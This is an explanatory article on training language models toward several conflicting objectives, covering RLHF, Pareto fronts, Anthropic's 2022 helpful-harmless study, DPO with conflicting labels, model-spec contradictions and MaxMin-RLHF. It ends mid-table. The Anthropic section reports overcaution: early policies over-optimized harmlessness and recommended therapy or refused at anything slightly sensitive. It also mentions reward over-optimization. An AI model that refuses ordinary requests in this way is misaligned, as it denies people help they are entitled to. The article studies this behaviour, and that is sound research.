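# Aligning one model to conflicting human preferences: why several objectives are harder than one

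## One reward, several rewards, and what it means for them to conflict

A large language model starts out as a program that continues text. If someone types a question, it may continue with an answer or with more questions like it, because both patterns occur in the text it learned from. Most engineers use "alignment" to mean the further training that turns such a program into an assistant whose answers people want.

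People want a model's answers to be helpful, accurate and short, and not to help anyone hurt somebody else. Each of these is an objective, meaning something the developers want the model to do well. Training requires numbers, so developers turn each objective into a reward, a number that scores an answer on that objective. The rewards often favour different answers to the same question, and the people who use the model often disagree about which answer is good. Researchers designed the standard training method for one reward, so we start with that simpler case.

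### Training on one reward

Nobody can write down a formula for a good answer, but people can usually say which of two answers is better. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) builds on that ability. In the experiments of *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), a person watched two short clips of an agent's behaviour and marked one as better, marked the two as equally good, or said that they could not compare them. The training data excluded the pairs that people could not compare. With language models, people compare two answers to the same prompt instead of two clips.

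The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. The link between that number and people's choices is the Bradley-Terry formula, which statisticians devised in 1952 for scoring things from pairwise comparisons:

P(people prefer A to B) = σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here r(A) is the reward of answer A, and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the two rewards are equal, the formula gives a 50% chance that a person picks A. If A's reward is higher by 1, the chance is 73%, and if it is higher by 2, the chance is 88%. Elo ratings in chess work in much the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving an estimate of who will win. Fitting the reward model means adjusting the network until it assigns high probability to the choices people made.

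This formula depends only on differences in reward, so adding 10 to the reward of every answer changes no prediction. The size of a difference measures how reliably people pick one answer over the other. If raters choose the safer answer 88% of the time and the more helpful answer 73% of the time, the difference in safety reward is twice the difference in helpfulness reward, whether or not anyone thinks safety matters twice as much. This is harmless with a single reward but awkward when developers add two rewards together, because separate comparisons on each objective don't show how much weight to give each one.

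The last stage trains the language model itself. Researchers call it the policy and treat it as a probability distribution over possible answers to a prompt. As Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment*, write it, the aim is to find the policy π that maximises the average of

r(x, y) − β · log( π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) )

where x is a prompt, y is an answer that the policy produces, and π_ref is a fixed reference model, normally the same language model as it stood before this stage. The second term is the KL penalty (KL is short for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another). It charges the policy for making an answer much more probable than the reference model does, and β sets the price.

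The penalty is there because the reward model is only an approximation. It was trained on human judgements of a limited range of answers, so a policy optimized hard enough for its score will produce answers that score well but that people dislike. This is called over-optimization, which means optimizing a reward past the point where it still tracks what people want. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper on OpenAI's InstructGPT models, gives this as the reason for a KL penalty on every token (a word or piece of a word) of the answer. The training objective also included a term, with its own coefficient, that kept the models learning from ordinary pretraining text.

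The best policy for this combined aim takes the reference model's probability for each answer, multiplies it by e^(r/β), and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1. If one answer's reward is 1 point higher than another's, training with β = 1 multiplies the odds in its favour by about 2.7. With β = 0.1 the factor is about 22,000, and the weaker answer almost disappears. So β controls whether the trained model still produces a range of answers or almost always gives the highest-scoring one.

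Several algorithms can train a model toward this aim. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), which OpenAI used for InstructGPT, samples answers from the policy and computes each answer's advantage, which is its score minus the score a second network predicted. PPO makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and the others less probable, and it limits how far one update can move the probabilities. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) replaces the second network's prediction with the average score of several answers sampled for the same prompt. Direct preference optimization (DPO) uses neither the reward model nor reinforcement learning. It rearranges the formula for the best policy to express the reward through the policy's own probabilities, relative to the reference model, and then fits those probabilities to the human comparisons with the Bradley-Terry formula.

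### Several rewards at once

A single reward model trained on everybody's overall judgements has to represent some average of what those people care about. As an alternative, Zhou and colleagues describe collecting separate judgements for each objective. BeaverTails, one dataset in their experiments, records which of two answers is more helpful and, separately, which is less harmful. Developers can fit one reward model to each set of judgements. Each answer then has a list of scores, called a vector, instead of a single number.

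A small invented example shows what changes. Someone asks an assistant which household cleaning products give off poisonous gas when mixed. The assistant could explain fully, naming the products and the amounts. It could refuse. Or it could give a partial answer, with a warning never to mix bleach with other cleaners and advice on what to do after breathing fumes, but no recipe. Suppose the scores are these:

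| Answer | Helpfulness | Safety |
|---|---|---|
| Full answer | 1 | 0 |
| Refusal | 0 | 1 |
| Partial answer | 0.4 | 0.4 |

With one reward, some answer always scores best or ties for best. With two, answers are usually compared by Pareto dominance, where one option dominates another if it scores at least as high on every objective and strictly higher on at least one. None of the three answers here dominates another. The full answer is more helpful than the partial answer (1 against 0.4) but less safe (0 against 0.4), and the refusal is safer than both but less helpful. A vaguer warning that scored (0.3, 0.3) would be dominated by the partial answer, which is better on both objectives, so nobody who cares about these two objectives would have a reason to choose the warning.

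Developers train policies, though, and a policy's score is an average over the answers it gives. The Pareto front is the set of policies that cannot be improved on one objective without losing on another. An answer that no other single answer dominates can still be dominated by a policy that mixes answers. For example, a policy that explains fully half the time and refuses half the time averages (0.5, 0.5), which dominates a policy that always gives the partial answer. People may not want the mixed policy, however, since each person who asks gets either the whole recipe or nothing.

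To train on several rewards with existing methods, developers usually combine them into a weighted sum, a technique called linear scalarization. They multiply each reward by a weight and add the results, with the weights typically adding up to 1. With weight w on helpfulness, the full answer scores w, the refusal scores 1 − w and the partial answer scores 0.4, so the partial answer never scores highest. Multi-objective RLHF (MORLHF) is ordinary RLHF on such a sum, repeated for each choice of weights. Each run produces one policy, and together the policies approximate the Pareto front, but this requires repeating a procedure that Zhou and colleagues call unstable and resource-heavy.

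Comparing two methods then means comparing two sets of policies. Zhou and colleagues check whether one method's front dominates the other's. Another common measure is the hypervolume, which condenses a front into one number. A researcher picks a reference point with poor scores and measures the region between that point and the front, where each combination of scores is matched or beaten by some policy in the set. With two objectives, the hypervolume is an area.

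For the three answers, with the reference point at (0, 0), the hypervolume is 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. All of it comes from the partial answer, because the other two each have a zero coordinate and so cover no area. If the reference point moves to (−1, −1), the full answer and the refusal together cover an area of 3, and the partial answer still adds only 0.16, so the same three answers now have a hypervolume of 3.16. A hypervolume therefore means little without its reference point, and it can be large even when the front has many points at the extremes and almost none in the middle.

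### Three things called conflict

Researchers use "conflict" for at least three situations, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Criteria conflict when they favour different answers to the same prompt. In the example, the full answer ranks first on helpfulness and the refusal ranks last, while the order is reversed on safety. Criteria can conflict even when people agree. If every rater accepted every number in the table and preferred the partial answer on balance, separate reward models fitted to helpfulness comparisons and safety comparisons would still rank the three answers in opposite orders.

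People can also disagree when there is only one criterion. An economics student and a ten-year-old may well disagree about which of two explanations of inflation is clearer, though both are judging only clarity. With several criteria, people can disagree in two ways. A chemistry teacher and the parent of a toddler might accept all the scores in the table but want different answers about cleaning products because they weight helpfulness and safety differently. Or they might dispute the scores, if the teacher sees no harm in facts that are printed on the bottle. Letting each user choose the weights resolves the disagreement over weights but not the one over scores. A preference conflict occurs when two objectives, or two people, favour different answers to the same prompt.

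Gradient conflict is a property of a training step. An objective's gradient is the direction of change in the network's parameters that raises its reward fastest. If g_h is the helpfulness gradient and g_s is the safety gradient, a small step along g_h changes the safety reward by roughly the step size times the dot product g_h · g_s. When that product is negative, the update that improves helpfulness makes safety worse.

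Whether this happens depends on what the policy currently does. Suppose the example has a fourth answer, a rambling paragraph that scores (0, 0), and a toy policy has one adjustable parameter per answer. If the policy rambles 70% of the time and gives each of the other answers 10% of the time, the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, because rambling less raises both rewards. Their cosine is 0.44, where 1 would mean identical directions and −1 opposite ones. Once the policy has stopped rambling and gives each of the other three answers a third of the time, the cosine is −0.97. The scores are the same in both cases, and helpfulness and safety favour different answers throughout, but the updates oppose each other only when the policy can no longer improve both rewards by rambling less.

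Training updates can also conflict when the preferences do not. Suppose developers train helpfulness on questions about recipes and safety on questions about medicine doses. Suppose also that every question has one answer that is best on both counts, which is long for recipes and short and cautious for doses. If the network has so far learned only a general tendency towards long or short answers, the two updates will push that tendency in opposite directions. More training may fix this as the network learns to tell the two kinds of question apart, but it cannot produce a reply about cleaning products that scores (1, 1) if no such reply exists.

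### The dispute over whether one number is enough

The idea that alignment involves several objectives is older than today's chat assistants. In *Human-aligned artificial intelligence is a multiobjective problem*, Vamplew, Dazeley and colleagues (2018) looked at the ethical, legal and safety-based frameworks that others had proposed for constraining AI systems. All of these frameworks required a decision-maker to consider several factors that might conflict.

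Three years later, four researchers at DeepMind published what looked like the opposite view. *Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) proposed that intelligence and its associated abilities arise in the service of maximising a reward. In their example, a squirrel's only goal is to reduce its hunger, but to do that in a real forest it must recognise good nuts, remember where it hid them, plan for later and mislead rivals about the location. Their practical evidence came largely from games. AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, trained only on wins and losses, yet it learned to balance influence against territory in Go, along with much else that earlier programmers had tried to build in piece by piece. They noted that a single number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, and they treated multi-objective learning as a special case that a solution to the general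 problem would cover.

Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, replied that vector rewards are the more general case. A single reward is a vector of length one, so a method that handles vectors also handles single rewards, but not the reverse. They pointed out that a weighted sum cannot reach every optimal trade-off, because no choice of weights favours solutions where the Pareto front curves inwards. Some preferences cannot be expressed as one number, such as a lexicographic rule under which any gain in safety, however small, outranks any gain in helpfulness. One could still number a short list of possible answers in the right order, but this fails when scores vary continuously. An agent that tracks its rewards separately can also adapt quickly when priorities change, since it has been learning about all the rewards throughout.

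The rest of the reply concerned safety and ethics. Silver and colleagues had supported their view with the example of an agent that earns a reward for each round pebble it collects and ends up founding a pebble-collecting corporation. Vamplew and colleagues thought this resembled the paperclip maximiser, the thought experiment in which a superintelligent machine consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They added that people disagree about ethics and that whoever specifies the rewards is unlikely to get them right on the first try. If a system has separate objectives, they argued, its overseers can at least see which trade-off it made.

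The two papers partly address different questions. Silver and colleagues asked where abilities come from, and suggested that almost any reward would produce them in a rich enough environment. They explicitly distinguished this from the older "reward hypothesis" of Richard Sutton, one of Silver's co-authors, which holds that every goal amounts to maximising the expected sum of a single reward. The older claim matters more to someone choosing a reward for an assistant, who can't settle for almost any reward. *The Reward Hypothesis is False* (2022) proves that some multi-objective tasks can't be expressed by any single Markovian reward, meaning one that depends only on the most recent step.

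*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) shows when the older claim is true. Under the paper's interpretation, a single Markovian reward can reproduce someone's preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy five axioms. Four are the classical von Neumann-Morgenstern conditions for rational choice under uncertainty, and the fifth concerns how preferences behave over time.

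Objectives with limits can violate independence, one of the classical conditions. Independence requires that if someone prefers A to B, they also prefer a coin flip between A and C to the same coin flip between B and C. A designer who wants the most helpful policy with an average safety of at least 0.4 prefers the partial answer about cleaning products to the full one, because the full answer has a safety score of 0 and fails the limit. Mixing each answer half and half with refusals gives average helpfulness and safety scores of (0.5, 0.5) for the full answer and (0.2, 0.7) for the partial answer. Both mixtures meet the limit, so the designer now prefers the one with full answers because it is more helpful. This reverses the original preference, so no single reward, averaged in the ordinary way, can reproduce the designer's preferences. Bowling and colleagues show the same violation in another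 small decision problem, and show that such limits can also violate a second axiom, continuity.

Limits of this sort are ordinary in engineering, so the response that a designer like this has no coherent goal seems hard to accept. The completeness axiom raises a similar doubt. It requires a verdict on every pair of options, even if the verdict is indifference, and Bowling and colleagues mention justice and mercy as values that some philosophers think cannot be ranked against each other. The raters in 2017 who said they could not compare two clips gave no such verdict, perhaps only because the clips were unclear, and the data that trained the reward model excluded their response.

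For an assistant that answers one prompt at a time, the objection to single rewards is narrower than the title of the 2021 reply suggests. A single reward can easily rank the partial answer first by giving it 1 and the other two answers 0. The difficulty arises because developers usually learn helpfulness and safety scores separately and then add them with fixed weights.

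## Anthropic's 2022 assistant: helpfulness and harmlessness in conflict

In 2022 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, trained an assistant to be both helpful and harmless and measured how much the two objectives conflicted. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that, as far as they knew, nobody had explicitly studied this tension before.

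Anthropic collected separate human comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. Crowdworkers talked with a language model, usually one with 52 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside the network), and saw two possible replies at each turn. For the helpfulness data, they asked for help with any text-based task, such as editing a document, and picked the reply that was more helpful and honest. For the harmlessness data, they did red-teaming, which means deliberately attacking a system to find its weaknesses. For instance, they tried to get the model to help plan a bank robbery or use toxic language, and picked the more harmful reply. Training then treated the other reply as the better one.

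Bai and colleagues mostly let the workers decide what counted as helpful or harmful. When the researchers labelled some of the comparisons themselves, they agreed with the workers only about 63% of the time, so some of the noise in the data may come from people judging differently rather than from conflict between the objectives.

The reply that a worker picked became the next turn of the conversation, so helpfulness conversations tended to get better as they went on, while red-teaming conversations tended to get worse. The worsening suited the researchers' other aim of finding out how badly the model could behave. They had also tried asking red-teamers to pick the less harmful reply, but some workers found it confusing to provoke harmful replies while rewarding harmless ones, and they made mistakes. The drawback of the final design was that the harmlessness data contained many bad replies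 and few very good replies to harmful requests.

### Training on one objective and testing on the other

Bai and colleagues trained reward models, which they call preference models, in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one experiment they kept the training set at 42,000 comparisons and varied its mix in steps of ten percentage points, from all helpfulness to all harmlessness. Reward models trained on only one kind of comparison did significantly worse than chance on the other kind.

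Each test has two replies, so a network that had learned nothing relevant would score about 50%. A score well below that means the network had learned something that regularly points to the wrong reply. The likely reason is that a reward model trained only on helpfulness gives high scores to full, obliging replies, and when someone wants to rob a bank, the obliging reply is usually the harmful one. A reward model trained only on red-teaming has the opposite problem, because it has learned to favour refusals and favours them for ordinary requests too.

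Reward models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons could score both kinds well, and the larger models were less sensitive to the exact proportions. Their average accuracy changed steeply near the two extremes but stayed fairly flat in between, so a modest share of either kind of data was enough. The small models had a more distinct best mixture. When Bai and colleagues raised the weight of the harmlessness comparisons in the training loss from 1 to 10, helpfulness accuracy fell by 7.4% in the smallest model but by only 1.5% in the largest.

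They suggest that a reward model trained on the mixture may in effect learn to classify the request and then score the reply by the standard for that kind of request. This was also the solution in the invented case of recipes and medicine doses. A larger network is probably better at telling a harmful request from a reasonable one.

Such a solution is possible because each comparison in this data has only one label. For example, no worker said which of the two replies to the bank robber was more helpful. The below-chance scores show that a standard learned on one set of prompts works badly on another. This is weaker evidence of a preference conflict than opposite labels on the same pair would be.

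When Bai and colleagues mixed their data with human comparisons of summaries, large reward models did as well on each task as models trained on that task alone. Combining two tasks therefore didn't explain the conflict between helpfulness and harmlessness, which they concluded was relatively unusual.

The helpfulness label also combined two objectives, since workers had to pick the more helpful and honest reply. In one test the researchers wrote, someone asks how US presidential elections work. In one reply, the assistant admits that it doesn't know and suggests a search. The other reply is a fluent explanation with several errors, such as giving 270 as the total number of electors rather than the number needed to win. The reward models scored the fluent reply much higher. When workers give a single verdict on two objectives, nobody can tell from the data which objective decided it, or whether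 the two conflicted.

### Refusals that were too easy to learn

The reinforcement learning stage had a different problem. Earlier in the project, many of the trained policies gave the same exaggerated response to anything slightly sensitive. For example, they recommended therapy or professional help whenever a user expressed any displeasure.

Bai and colleagues traced this to over-optimization of harmlessness while helpfulness was still under-optimized. They followed one policy through training and scored its replies to the two kinds of prompt separately. Its harmlessness score rose to the top end of the scores in the human comparisons, where a reward model has few examples to learn from, while its helpfulness score stayed well within the normal range. Their KL penalty probably did little to slow the over-optimization, because they set it so low that it typically took less than 0.1 points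 off the reward. They thought the penalty might be unnecessary.

The policy improved faster on harmlessness than on helpfulness because harmlessness was easier to learn. To score well on a red-teaming prompt, a policy probably only has to recognise the request as harmful and reply with something like "I can't answer that." Helpfulness requires a different good answer to every question. Collecting more red-teaming data of the same kind wouldn't have helped much, because if a refusal counts as the least harmful reply, a policy that already refuses can't become more harmless.

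Bai and colleagues wanted a model that explains why a request is harmful and perhaps talks the person out of it, which they nicknamed a "hostage negotiator". The red-teaming data had so few good replies to harmful requests that a model could hardly learn this from it. The researchers partly fixed the problem by using a larger share of helpfulness prompts during reinforcement learning. For future work, they recommended having workers pick the best reply instead of the worst.

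The finished assistant, trained for both helpfulness and harmlessness, was much harder to red-team than a model trained only for helpfulness, but workers who judged helpfulness alone still preferred the helpfulness-only model. However, on prompts written by professional writers, workers preferred the finished assistant's replies to the writers' own 56% of the time, compared with 51% for the helpfulness-only model. Bai and colleagues attributed this to the unusual prompts, few of which were adversarial. If so, how much helpfulness is lost by training for harmlessness depends a good deal on what people ask.

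Much of the measured conflict had causes other than conflicting values. Some reflected the limited capacity of small reward models and shrank as the models grew. Some came from a dataset in which refusing was the best available behaviour. Bai and colleagues still expected part of the tension to be real, with caution slightly reducing performance. That seems right for requests like the one about cleaning products, where no reply can be both a full recipe and entirely safe. But we can't tell from their experiments how large this part is, because nobody judged the same pair of replies on both objectives.

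### Opposite labels on the same pair

Later datasets, including BeaverTails, record both helpfulness and harmlessness judgements for the same pair of responses. When the two judgements disagree, a larger network cannot remove the conflict by treating different prompts differently. The mechanism is easiest to see in DPO, because it trains directly on such pairs.

For a prompt x with answers A and B, define the policy's margin for A as

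m = β · [ log( π(A|x) / π_ref(A|x) ) − log( π(B|x) / π_ref(B|x) ) ]

The margin is zero at the start of training, when the policy and the reference model are the same, and it rises as the policy makes A more likely relative to B. If people found A more helpful, the DPO loss for helpfulness is −log σ(m), and training reduces it by raising m. If they found B less harmful, the loss for harmlessness is −log σ(−m), and training reduces it by lowering m. Now add the losses, with weight w on helpfulness and 1 − w on harmlessness. The slope of the total with respect to m works out as

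σ(m) − w

so the loss is lowest where σ(m) = w. With equal weights, that means m = 0. The two updates cancel from the first step, and the pair teaches the policy nothing. With w = 0.8, the loss is lowest at a margin of about 1.4 in favour of A. Had both objectives favoured A, the loss would have kept falling as the margin grew, whatever the weights.

This is a reasonable compromise between A and B, and it shifts with the weight as it should. But it concerns only those two answers, so if a third answer is better than both, a conflicting pair does not steer the policy towards it.

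Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality*, use the same weighted sum of DPO losses to introduce the problem. They write the two losses as negatives of each other, but both losses are always positive, and only their gradients point in opposite directions. To test how much conflicting pairs matter in practice, they trained models on equal-sized sets in which 0%, 30%, 60% or 90% of the pairs conflicted, and compared the resulting Pareto fronts.

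The experiment covered two datasets. In BeaverTails the objectives were helpfulness and harmlessness. In HelpSteer, a dataset of answers with scores for several attributes, they were correctness and verbosity, meaning how long and detailed an answer is. The base model was Alpaca-7B, a small instruction-following model, and Li and colleagues repeated the BeaverTails test on a version of LLaMA-2-7B. They used two training methods:

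- **DPO soups** trains a separate model for each objective and then averages the models' parameters according to the chosen weights.
- **MODPO**, the method from the paper by Zhou and colleagues, first trains DPO models for all objectives but one. It then uses the scores from those models to adjust the margins in the DPO loss for the remaining objective.

In every setting, the front got worse as the share of conflicting pairs grew. Average performance fell on all the objectives under both methods, more for helpfulness and harmlessness than for correctness and verbosity. With DPO soups and 90% conflicting pairs, the front came close to the model's performance before preference training. LLaMA-2-7B started higher than Alpaca-7B but showed the same decline.

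Removing conflicting pairs had one drawback. It shortened the front, so changing the weights had less effect on the model's behaviour. Li and colleagues guess that filtering made the data less varied. There is also a simpler reason, which is that only conflicting pairs distinguish the two objectives. If no pairs conflict, helpfulness and harmlessness have identical labels throughout, and two models trained on identical labels have little to trade off.

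Li and colleagues' experiment doesn't show that contradictory updates caused the decline. Each conflicting pair they added replaced one in which the same answer was better on both objectives. A training set with 90% conflict therefore has very few examples of how to improve on both at once, and this alone would lower the Pareto front. In DPO soups, each model also trains on only one objective, so no training step includes opposite labels. The objectives are combined only when the two models' parameters are averaged.

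Conflict between objectives is common in real data. Li and colleagues found it in 53.83% of BeaverTails pairs. In HelpSteer, it rose from 11.86% with three objectives to 17.94% with five, since each added objective can conflict with the others. Half of the BeaverTails pairs would conflict even if the two labels were unrelated, so in that dataset, knowing which answer is more helpful barely helps predict which is more harmless. Bai and colleagues saw a much stronger opposition when they trained on one objective and tested on the other.

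### Adding answers that are better on both

To avoid discarding more than half of a dataset, Li and colleagues tried to add the missing third answer. They start with one DPO model per objective and combine the models' predictions at several different weights to generate new answers. They then prompt the models to criticise and rewrite those answers. They keep a new answer only if the DPO models' own scores rank it above both original answers on every objective. Finally, they train the models on conflict-free pairs in which the new answer is preferred to one of the originals.

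Li and colleagues obtained 2,102 such answers from 2,500 conflicting BeaverTails pairs (84%) and 369 from 582 HelpSteer pairs (63%). The resulting fronts were better than those of all the methods they compared, and on BeaverTails they report average gains of 2.1 points in helpfulness reward and 3.0 in harmlessness reward. Further training on the original conflicting labels did worse than every alternative they tried. The new answers gave no benefit when they applied the method to pairs that didn't conflict, which suggests that the gain came from dealing with conflict rather than from extra training.

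I would not rely on the 84% figure, because the models that generated the answers also determined which ones passed. If it is accurate, most conflicts in BeaverTails arose because both answers were mediocre, and better answers existed.

A separate reward model scored the new answers 0.4 points lower on helpfulness than the more helpful of the originals, but clearly higher on harmlessness. In one published example, the question is how the United States should prevent people on welfare from having children. The rewritten answer opens with a sentence about people's right to make their own reproductive choices, then repeats the original answer almost word for word.

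Li and colleagues also tested this repair only on the full datasets, not on the subsets with 0% to 90% conflict, so it is unclear how much of the earlier decline it would undo. The repair cannot work for some pairs because, for example, no answer about cleaning products could be both more helpful than the full recipe and safer than a refusal.

### Contradictions in written principles

Developers now also write documents, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that describe how a model should behave, and use language models to judge answers against them. If two principles in such a document favour different answers, the labels can conflict even without crowdworkers. In a post about its research on this problem, Anthropic describes the resulting training signals as "mixed, or blurrier".

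In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) started with 3,307 values that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of these values and had language models write requests that forced a choice between the two values in each pair. One request was for a paragraph telling a company's board, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will definitely halve its IT costs. The main analysis covers about 300,000 of these requests.

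Twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI answered each request. Another model scored every answer on each of the request's two values, from 0 (strongly opposing the value) to 6 (strongly favouring it). Zhang and colleagues measured disagreement as the standard deviation of the scores on whichever value divided the models more. At least one pair of models disagreed significantly on over 220,000 requests, and most of the models diverged substantially on more than 70,000. The requests were designed to be difficult, so these counts don't measure how often ordinary users run into such conflicts.

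Models can disagree even when nothing is wrong with the rules. To check whether the rules were at fault, Zhang and colleagues had three language models judge five OpenAI models' answers against the Model Spec, with the majority deciding. An answer failed if the judges found it non-compliant or ambiguous.

| Scenarios sampled | At least one model fails | All five models fail |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 23.9% | 1.1% |
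| High disagreement among all twelve models | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among the OpenAI models | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column is more informative. Widely varying answers are more likely to include one that breaks a rule, but they should also be more likely to include an acceptable one. If all five fail, there may be no acceptable answer. Zhang and colleagues found cases like this where the Model Spec tells the model to assume that users have good intentions but also restricts dangerous information, so helping breaks one principle and refusing breaks the other. Still, hard requests could make models disagree and judges find fault even where the Model Spec doesn't contradict itself.

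The judges also disagreed with one another, with each pair reaching the same verdict on roughly 70% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and an OpenAI model wrote it. OpenAI's o3 judged the answer compliant because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet judged that leaving out established science violated the principle of factual accuracy. If judges like these label training data, the same answer can be labeled compliant or noncompliant depending on the judge.

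Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, argue that disagreement between models is only an indirect sign of faulty rules. Models may differ because of their training or abilities, and if they all resolve a contradiction in the same way, they won't disagree. The researchers therefore checked the text directly. They divided the Model Spec into 405 rules, grouped related rules with the same level of authority, and asked a language model to find situations in which no answer could satisfy two rules at once. They left out conflicts between levels because the Model Spec already ranks the levels.

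The researchers confirmed five of the language model's 13 candidates. In one, a user asks for comments to be added to code that contains a syntax error, and wants only code in reply. The editing rule requires leaving everything else unchanged, but under another rule code should normally run. Xie and colleagues reported all five cases to the Model Spec's developers, who responded positively and began discussing them internally.

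The search found only five conflicts, compared with the thousands of scenarios that divided the models, but the standard was much stricter. A conflict didn't count if an example or exception elsewhere in the document resolved it, and the search may have missed others. Most of the disagreement that Zhang and colleagues measured probably comes from principles that leave room for interpretation, and relatively little from rules that strictly contradict each other.

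Developers can fix an unclear rule by adding to it. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) describes a procedure in which models from different companies judge the same conversations under a written set of rules. When they disagree, an AI tool traces the disagreement to a particular passage and drafts a change for a person to review. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) contrasts clear rules and decision procedures with cultivating good judgement in the model. Relying on judgement avoids some contradictions in the written rules, but someone still has to decide which answer to reward when helpfulness and harmlessness favour different ones.

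## MaxMin-RLHF: one reward model for people who disagree

Standard RLHF combines all the comparisons into one dataset and fits one reward model to them, even when the people who compare answers disagree. A small invented example shows how this affects a minority.

Suppose 80% of annotators prefer answer A to answer B and pick A 90% of the time. The other 20% prefer B and pick A only 10% of the time. If everyone makes the same number of comparisons, the share that A wins is

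0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74

Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a reward difference of log(0.74 / 0.26), or about 1.05 in A's favour. A reward model fitted to the majority alone would put A ahead by 2.2, and one fitted to the minority alone would put it behind by the same amount. The pooled reward therefore understates how strongly the majority prefers A and has the wrong sign for the minority.

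The effect on the policy depends on the KL penalty. If the reference model gives A and B equally often, the best policies give A this often:

| KL penalty | Pooled reward | Majority's own reward | Minority's own reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strong (β = 1) | 74% | 90% | 10% |
| Weak (β = 0.1) | 99.997% | almost always | almost never |

With the strong penalty, the policy reproduces the mixture in the data, and the minority still gets its preferred answer about a quarter of the time. With the weak penalty, B appears about once in 35,000 answers.

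Each group's loss is how much lower the pooled policy scores than the group's own best policy, counting both the group's reward and the KL penalty. With β = 1, the minority loses 1.16 points and the majority 0.10. With β = 0.1, the minority loses 2.20 and the majority almost nothing. The pooled reward is the same in both cases, but lowering β optimizes the policy harder for it, which turns a 74% preference into a near-certainty.

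### What the impossibility result proves

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, prove a general version of this and call it an impossibility result. Their "alignment gap" is the loss just calculated. For a minority group, their bound is

gap ≥ λ / (64 β² L D²) · ε(1 − η)

Here η is the group's share of the population that gives feedback, and ε measures how distinctive its choices are. With only two groups, ε is the distance between their choice probabilities, which is 0.8 in the example. D is an upper limit on the size of the numerical features that describe each answer, λ reflects how varied those features are, and L grows as the policy's rarest answer becomes rarer.

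The factor ε(1 − η) measures how far a group's preferences are from the pooled data. For the minority it is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, the difference between its own rate of choosing A (10%) and the pooled rate (74%). For the majority it is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, the difference between 90% and 74%. The factor is larger for a group that is smaller or has more unusual preferences.

The proof assumes that the population divides into a finite number of groups, each choosing by the Bradley-Terry formula with a reward that is linear in fixed features. It also assumes unlimited data, a single reward that reproduces the pooled choice rates exactly, and one group that is more distinctive than any other. Finally, it assumes that every answer keeps some minimum probability.

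The constants in the bound are unreliable. At one step, the proof should square ε(1 − η) but doesn't, which makes the guaranteed loss too large. Restoring the square would turn 0.64 into 0.41 and leave the bound above zero. In the example, the loss can't exceed 2.2 however weak the penalty is, and as the penalty weakens, L grows so fast that the bound shrinks towards zero despite the β². So the theorem supports the claim that some loss exists but gives little idea of its size.

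"Impossibility" is also a strong word for this result. The theorem compares the pooled policy with one made for a single group. If two groups have different best policies, any policy that treats them alike is suboptimal for at least one of them, however many reward models its developers used. The result doesn't rule out a policy that both groups find acceptable, or a third answer that both prefer to A and B.

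### Training for the worst-off group

Chakraborty and colleagues take their remedy from social choice theory, the study of how to combine individual preferences into a collective decision. The theory's egalitarian rule is that society should make its worst-off member as well off as possible.

MaxMin-RLHF first sorts annotators into groups. It starts with several reward models and assigns each annotator to the one that best predicts all of that person's choices. It then retrains each reward model on the annotators assigned to it, and repeats both steps until the groups stop changing. During reinforcement learning, it finds the group that currently has the lowest average reward and updates the policy to increase that group's reward, with the usual KL penalty.

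In the invented example, suppose each group gives its preferred answer a reward of 1.1 and the other answer −1.1. Any policy that gives A more than half the time leaves the minority worse off, so the MaxMin policy gives A and B equally often. It would do the same if the minority were 1% of the population. The obvious objection is that the method lowers the majority's reward to raise the minority's, regardless of how large the majority is.

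The method also has to compare rewards between groups. Adding 1 to both of the minority's rewards doesn't change its predicted choices, but it makes the minority look better off, so the MaxMin policy gives A 73% of the time instead of 50%. Developers can't determine the right zero point from pairwise comparisons alone.

Chakraborty and colleagues first tested GPT-2, a small language model, on film reviews. A simulated majority of 80% preferred positive reviews and a minority of 20% preferred short ones. These preferences are compatible, since a review can easily be both positive and short. Ordinary RLHF produced positive but wordy reviews, while MaxMin-RLHF produced reviews that satisfied both groups.

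The larger experiments used Tulu2-7B, a model with 7 billion parameters, and GPT-4 simulated the annotators. One group wanted answers an elementary school student could understand, and the other wanted answers only a PhD student in the field could understand. With equal numbers of each, a single reward model predicted 66.8% of the first group's choices and 70.4% of the second's. Its accuracy on the minority fell to 48.8% at a ratio of 2 to 1 and to 42.0% at 10 to 1, while its accuracy on the majority stayed near 72%.

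The researchers then trained policies for this pair of preferences and two others. GPT-4 compared each policy's answers with those of the original Tulu2-7B on 50 prompts. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each policy won, with the majority's preference first.

| Training | Simple / expert | Concise / detailed | Friendly / unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| MaxMin-RLHF | 57.5 / 60.0 | 54.5 / 56.0 | 57.8 / 55.6 |
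| One reward, groups 1:1 | 56.0 / 52.0 | 53.7 / 54.0 | 55.9 / 52.6 |
| One reward, groups 2:1 | 57.8 / 44.0 | 55.6 / 51.7 | 55.6 / 48.9 |
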